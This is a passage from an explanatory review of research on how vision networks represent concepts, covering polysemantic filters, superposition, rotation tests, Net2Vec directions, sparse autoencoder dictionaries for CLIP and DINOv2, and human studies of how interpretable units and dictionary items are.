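Each of the four explanations may be true of some filters. Noise can't explain most of them, because AlexNet's score for a class fell by two fifths when Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed the 247 or so filters that were not discriminative for that class. Many of those filters could still duplicate each other. Mu and Andreas found a unit that detects vertical rails, a pattern that has no label, and they judged 31% of the units they inspected to be polysemantic.

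Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic filters. On this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Suppose a layer has four units and each feature activates two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can store six features, and each unit responds to three of them. An annotator who looks at one unit might see wheels, paws and lettering, and would say it matches no single concept. Later layers can still distinguish a wheel from a paw because each also activates a different second unit.

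With 256 filters, this code would have 32,640 pairs, but it becomes ambiguous when features occur together. If a wheel activates units 1 and 2 and a paw activates units 3 and 4, a patch that contains both activates all four units. A patch that contains two other features, one coded by units 1 and 3 and the other by units 2 and 4, activates the same four. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present in the same place.

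A concept can also be spread over several filters without superposition. A layer with 256 filters could represent 256 features with one filter each, but training might still spread each feature over several filters. Then 256 well-chosen combinations of filters would separate all the features, whereas superposition would require more than 256.

Researchers call such a combination a direction. The activations at one position of the image define a point in a space with one axis per filter, and the combination's weights define a direction in that space. A single filter corresponds to a direction along one axis.

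### Rotating the axes

If concepts had no tendency to line up with single filters, random directions would match concepts about as often as filters do. Zhou and colleagues point out that an earlier study had found no difference between the two. They tested this on the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet by replacing the 256 activations at each position with 256 new values:

*r* = *Qa*

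Here, *a* is the list of original activations, and *Q* is a random rotation, so each new value is a weighted sum of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because the reverse rotation recovers *a* exactly.

Suppose one unit responds to wheels with activation *w* and another to grass with activation *g*. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new units with activations 0.71(*w* + *g*) and 0.71(*g* − *w*). The first new unit responds to both wheels and grass, so it is a poor detector of either. But the two new values together still determine *w* and *g*.

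After the rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts in Network Dissection. Partial rotations had smaller effects, and the effect grew with the angle. The number of matches also fell in two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

The researchers also tested whether a network could learn from the rotated values by retraining the layers after the convolutional ones. Retraining raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. Single filters therefore match concepts far more often than random directions do, but the network can classify images about as accurately without this alignment. A likely reason for the alignment is that AlexNet sets negative values to zero separately for each filter, which makes the filters' axes different from other directions.

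The earlier study judged directions by the images that activated them most strongly. Zhou and colleagues found that this can be misleading. For heads, the top images of a rotated direction looked very consistent, but the direction matched heads less well across the whole image collection.

However, the rotation test compares filters only with random directions. In a layer of 256 filters, a random direction typically gives each filter a weight of about 1/16, so even a perfect wheel filter would contribute little to that direction. A direction chosen to match wheels could match them much better than any single filter does.

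### Choosing the weights for each concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned such directions from labelled images. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 682 concepts that have outlines in Broden, the image collection behind Network Dissection. For each concept, they learned a weight *wₖ* for every filter *k* and used the weights to outline the concept in photographs:

*M*(*x*) = σ(Σₖ *wₖ* · [*Aₖ*(*x*) > *Tₖ*])

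The term in square brackets is 1 wherever the filter's activation is among its highest 0.5%, and 0 elsewhere. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as part of the concept if the result is above one half, which happens when the weights of the active filters add up to more than zero. If the concept is wheels, a filter that fires on wheels would get a positive weight, and one that fires on dinner plates might get a negative one.

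The researchers compared the result with the best single filter for the same concept. They chose the weights and the best filter on one set of images and measured the IoU on another. In a second test, with 1,189 concepts, they used each filter's average activation to predict whether the concept was anywhere in the photograph. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best filter:

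| AlexNet layer | Outlining the concept | Detecting its presence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less informative than they look, because a combination can always copy the best filter by giving the others a weight of zero. With perfect learning, it would hardly ever do worse. The failures mostly involved concepts with few training images or, in the outlining test, objects that covered less than 1% of the picture. Of the 133 failures to detect presence in layer 5, 103 were for concepts with at most 20 training examples.

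The size of the improvement is better evidence. Combining filters improved scores by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five to six in AlexNets trained without them. Fong and Vedaldi take the larger improvement as a sign that the AlexNets trained without labels spread concepts over more filters. This may help explain why Network Dissection found few object detectors in networks trained without labels.

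#### How many filters does a concept need?

Fong and Vedaldi also limited how many filters each combination could use. Scores for outlining a concept peaked at eight filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Scores for detecting whether a concept was present stopped improving at around 50 filters for most types of concept.

The figure of eight filters for parts is only a rough guide, because scores for parts fell when more filters were available, which should not happen if the learning works well. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to unstable learning, since parts are small and hard to outline. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' genetic algorithm chose 18 filters per part on average, but it searched for a different kind of combination.

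Concepts also share filters. Layer 5 has 256 filters for 682 concepts, so each filter is the best match for 2.7 concepts on average. Sharing is therefore unavoidable and doesn't show that a filter is polysemantic. One filter did well on sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responded to the torsos of farm animals. Many other filters were not the best match for any concept.

#### How both results can hold

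The rotation test suggests that single filters are special, although Net2Vec suggests that one filter is not enough to represent a concept. These results are compatible because the learned combinations rely most on filters that already match the concept. For 82% of the concepts in layer 5, filters that did better on their own also tended to have larger positive weights.

If a concept is spread evenly over eight filters, each has a weight of 1/√8, or about 0.35, in a direction of length 1, compared with about 0.06 for a filter in a random direction. Any one of the eight then gives an incomplete but recognisable version of the concept, while a random direction gives almost nothing. In support of this, Fong and Vedaldi found that the best filter for a concept often did not fire strongly on individual photographs that contained the concept, even when the images that activated the filter most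 looked convincing.

A learned direction shows what information is in the layer, but the network may not use that direction. The direction may also track concepts other than the one it is named after. Fong and Vedaldi compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the outlining test, the direction closest to "wheel" was "bicycle" (0.86). In the presence test, "wheel" was about as close to "road" (0.51) as to "bicycle" (0.52). A road in a photograph is good evidence that the photograph also contains a wheel, so a direction for a part can draw on the background.

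#### Directions chosen without labels

Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, can be found without labels. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) removed these components from AlexNet one after another. In most layers, this lowered accuracy more than removing the units that varied most. They conclude that explanations of networks like AlexNet should use directions such as principal components rather than single units.

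The result shows that much of the activity AlexNet depends on is spread across filters. But the comparison favours principal components, because by definition a given number of them captures at least as much variation as the same number of units. A direction along which activity varies a lot can also mix several concepts. And since a layer has no more principal components than units, there are too few for each feature to have its own if the layer stores more features than it has units.

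### Clusters of activation patterns

Wang and colleagues also needed no labels to find their part detectors, which were clusters of activation patterns. In the fourth block of VGG16's layers, which has 512 filters, the number of clusters they found ranged from 176 for cars to 257 for motorbikes.

They scaled every pattern to the same length before clustering, so that only the relative activations of the filters mattered. On seven landmarks of cars, such as wheels and headlights, the best clusters had a mean AP of 48% with the scaling and 35% without it, compared with 38% for the best single filters. The mix of active filters therefore seems to matter more for identifying a part than how strongly they fire.

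There were several times as many clusters as named parts, so the researchers also examined what the other clusters responded to. They describe four groups:

- clusters for a single part, often with several clusters for different regions of the same part
- clusters for two to four parts that look alike, such as a car's side and front windows
- clusters for background, such as sky around aeroplanes and tracks under trains
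- a few clusters with no obvious meaning

These are much the same groups that the annotators found among AlexNet's filters, but the group without a clear meaning is far smaller. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the clusters had patches that looked much alike, compared with about 30% of the filters. This is a rough estimate based on their own inspection. The comparison also favours the clusters, because they fitted the clusters to one kind of vehicle, whereas the filters have to work for all of ImageNet's classes.

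Clusters that cover several similar parts suggest that some filters seem polysemantic only because those parts look alike. For example, an annotator who labels side and front windows separately might count two concepts for a filter that responds to a single pattern found in both.

Some of the parts in this study also include background. Wang and colleagues wrote their own list of parts, with descriptions such as "front bumper and ground". This makes sense for a detector applied to square patches, because the bottom of a bumper nearly always appears with road beneath it. But in a count that separates parts from background, such a pattern doesn't clearly belong to either category.

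### Dictionaries larger than the layer

Clustering assigns each position to one cluster, although a patch can contain a wheel, red paint and a shadow at the same time. Sparse autoencoders allow several items to be active together. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations at one position as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a common version:

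*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

Here, *x* is the list of activations, and *f* gives the strength of each dictionary item. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one item, so *x̂* is the reconstruction that the active items produce together. Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active items, so a larger λ leaves fewer items active. In the example with four units and six features, an ideal dictionary would have six items, one for each pair of units, and each item would have a single meaning.

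#### Curves that no unit detected

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) tested the method on the five early layers that Olah and colleagues had sorted by hand. The dictionaries were two to eight times as large as the layers or branches they described. InceptionV1 has well-known units that respond to curves at particular angles, but some angles have no unit. When Gorton showed the network artificial curves, some dictionary items responded to the missing angles, so the network had apparently stored these curves in combinations of units.

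The dictionary also split up units with mixed responses. Olah and colleagues had found units that respond to curves in two very different orientations. One of these split mainly into three items, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third item was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The third item's maximum activation fell, and those of the two single-curve items rose. A unit that Olah and colleagues could not classify turned out to combine brightness gradients at various angles with colour contrasts and stripes.

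These examples are good evidence for superposition, because the items account for both the gaps and the mixtures. Gorton also looked at images from ten levels of activation, which guards against relying only on the images that activate a unit most strongly. But the study doesn't count how many units divide in this way. It also covers edges, curves and textures, because layers this early contain few detectors for object parts.

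#### Removing sand or grass

Stevens and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and computes a list of activations for each patch. CLIP learned from captioned images, and DINOv2 from images alone.

To test an item, the researchers changed its strength in *f*, reconstructed the activations and added back the original reconstruction error, so that nothing else changed. They then ran the part of the network that labels each region of the photograph. Suppressing an item for "sand" or "grass" removed that concept and left the rest of the scene unchanged. This is stronger evidence of a separate background concept than a response to grass would be, though it comes from selected examples.

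Other items respond to neither parts nor background. One in CLIP's dictionary responds to Brazil. It fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not on the Argentinian flag or Machu Picchu. The closest item in DINOv2's dictionary fires on some of the same pictures, but its strongest ImageNet examples are lamps.

### Concepts that fire away from the object

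A much larger dictionary for DINOv2, described in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, October 2025), raised a more basic problem for any division into part and background. The dictionary comes from an autoencoder with 32,000 items, trained on a version of DINOv2 that has 768 activations per patch. About eight items are active per patch, and together they account for more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

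The researchers then examined which items matter for recognising ImageNet classes. They trained a simple classifier on DINOv2's activations and multiplied each item's average strength by its effect on the class score. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important items was what they call an "Elsewhere" item. In a photograph of a rabbit, such an item fires on many patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself.

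In photographs that contain a rabbit, one item in effect marks the patches that are not the rabbit. A map of where it fires would suggest a background detector. Fel and colleagues tested what caused the activation by covering random areas of the photograph thousands of times and recording how the item's strength changed. Covering the rabbit changed it the most, even though the item fired elsewhere, and the item did not fire at all when the rabbit was missing.

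This is possible because every patch in a vision transformer can draw on information from all the others. Fel and colleagues suggest this makes recognition more robust. The classifier averages over all patches, so when evidence for "rabbit" is spread across many of them, some can remain even if something hides part of the animal.

If a filter fires on the background in response to a nearby object, an annotator who saw only the bright areas would label it as background, while someone who covered up parts of the photograph would call it an object detector. Both definitions are reasonable, but they agree only when a filter fires on the thing that activates it. That is a safer assumption for AlexNet, where only pixels in a limited area around an activation affect it. Even there, a filter that fires on the grass beside a cow could be responding to the cow's outline.

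"Elsewhere" items could also affect tests that disturb the background. If an item carries evidence about the rabbit in patches of grass, noise on the grass might disrupt that evidence. This may partly explain why vision transformers seemed to depend less on core regions than convolutional networks did in the noise tests by Singla and colleagues, but neither study tested this explanation.

#### How common is the mismatch?

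Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, made a partial count for a large version of CLIP. They traced each feature's activation back through the network to the patches that caused it. To check this method, they started with a blank image and added patches in order of importance. The activation returned faster when they ranked patches by causal effect than when they ranked them by how strongly the feature fired there.

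They then inspected the first 100 items in each layer by hand. Mismatches between the location of an activation and its cause were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. One of their examples, an item they call "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of floor, but the cause was a combination of spilled pills and a frowning face.

The 14% comes from 100 items, so random variation alone could put the true share anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that their judgements are subjective. Their figure doesn't separate parts from background, but it roughly indicates how many items an annotator could put in the wrong category by looking only at where they fire.

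#### Borders, lighting and position

Other items in the DINOv2 dictionary are just as hard to classify. The 50 items that matter most for dividing a photograph into labelled regions all fire along the outlines of objects. Hundreds of others fire only on the network's registers, extra lists of activations that don't belong to any patch. These items respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or motion blur. Three items fire throughout the collection and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

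Fel and colleagues doubt that a list of directions fully describes the network. Many of the directions resemble each other more than the usual theory of superposition predicts. The researchers propose that a patch's activations are a sum of several mixtures of typical examples. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a region around a typical example, with no sharp boundary.

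### Can people tell what a unit or dictionary item responds to?

A unit may respond consistently and still be hard to name, so some researchers test whether people can predict its behaviour. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this for 767 units in nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. For each unit, they showed people nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. People then saw two new images and had to choose the one that activated the unit more.

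People were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of the trials. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014, even though some were far more accurate or were trained on hundreds of times as many images.

This looks much better than the 20% of filter-class pairs that had a consistent concept in AlexNet, but the test is easier. People can recognise a resemblance without having a word for it, so filters with unnamed patterns can pass. Polysemantic units can pass too, because if the nine images show four wheels and five paws, a person only has to notice a paw in one of the new images.

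The two new images were also the strongest and weakest in the whole collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks using less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and accuracy fell sharply. People had learned what the unit's top images look like but could not predict much of its other behaviour.

#### Right answers without understanding

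Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced a unit's nine strongest images with images from the middle of its range, which carry little information about what it detects. People's accuracy was still above the 50% expected by chance, at 60.0% for units in a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units in a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. People could still study the weakest images and rule out the new image that resembled them.

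The original scores were 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Colin and colleagues argue that the correct ranking is the reverse, because the ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline and the transformer 27. But the ranking depends on how the scores are corrected. The ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and the transformer about 46, so each gained roughly 57% of what was possible, which would make them equal. The control experiment clearly shows that the raw scores are too high, but it is weaker evidence about which network is easier to understand.

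#### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that don't ask people to choose between images. To avoid polysemantic units, they used dictionary items from sparse autoencoders instead. From each of six vision transformers, they took the three most important items for each of 559 photographs. For each item, people saw nine images that strongly activated it, maps of the regions that caused the activation, and an artificial image designed to activate it.

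In one test, people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought the item would respond. A click on the highest point of the item's true response map scored 100, and a click at a point of average value scored 50. In the other test, people described the item in their own words. An automatic method measured how well each description fitted the item's top images (plausibility) and how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

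| Model | Learned from | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

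Plausibility ranges from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions of unrelated items average 0.19. On all three measures of understanding, the two models trained on labels did better than the other four, general-purpose models trained on much larger collections. A model's performance on visual tasks did not predict how understandable its items were.

People were most confident about DINOv2's items, yet DINOv2 had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement. Counts based on one annotator's labels may therefore be unreliable, because an annotator can type "wheel" without hesitation and be wrong.

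#### Focal activations

The best predictor of these scores was how focal a model's items were, meaning how concentrated their activation was in a small area. Across the six models, the rank correlation was 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The scoring rule for clicks doesn't explain this, because most places on a focal map are below the average and a random click would score less than 50. Colin and colleagues suggest that a small region gives people something definite to look at, while a diffuse one makes them guess what its different areas share.

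But the correlations compare only six models, and other differences between the models could explain them. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how localised an individual unit's activation was and how well people understood the unit. Their task was different, and they tested units instead of dictionary items, so the two results are not in direct conflict.

If people do find it easier to interpret a filter that is active in one small area, their counts are probably biased towards parts. A wheel filter is active in one compact area, while a filter for lighting or fur may be active over half the picture. An annotator would be more likely to recognise the wheel filter, even if both filters were equally consistent.

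The 2026 study did not test units in the same way as dictionary items, so it doesn't show that dictionary items are easier to understand. The evidence that learned directions do better comes mainly from how well they match labelled concepts and from examples such as the missing curves.

### Shares of parts and background in a dictionary

No study seems to have reported what shares of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary respond to parts and to background. Wang and colleagues sorted their clusters into similar groups but did not publish a percentage for each. Fel and colleagues have put their 32,000 items online, so someone could count them, but they would have to decide whether to classify an item by where it fires or by where the cause of its firing lies.

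The size of the dictionary would also affect the result. If a dictionary of 100 items has ten for parts and ten for background, a larger one might split each part item into five more specific ones, such as wheels from the side and wheels at an angle, and leave the rest unchanged. Parts would then make up 50 of 140 items, or 36% instead of 10%, and background would fall to 7%, although the network was the same. Measuring each type by its total contribution to the class scores, instead of by its number of items, would reduce this problem, because splitting an item mostly divides its contribution among the new ones.
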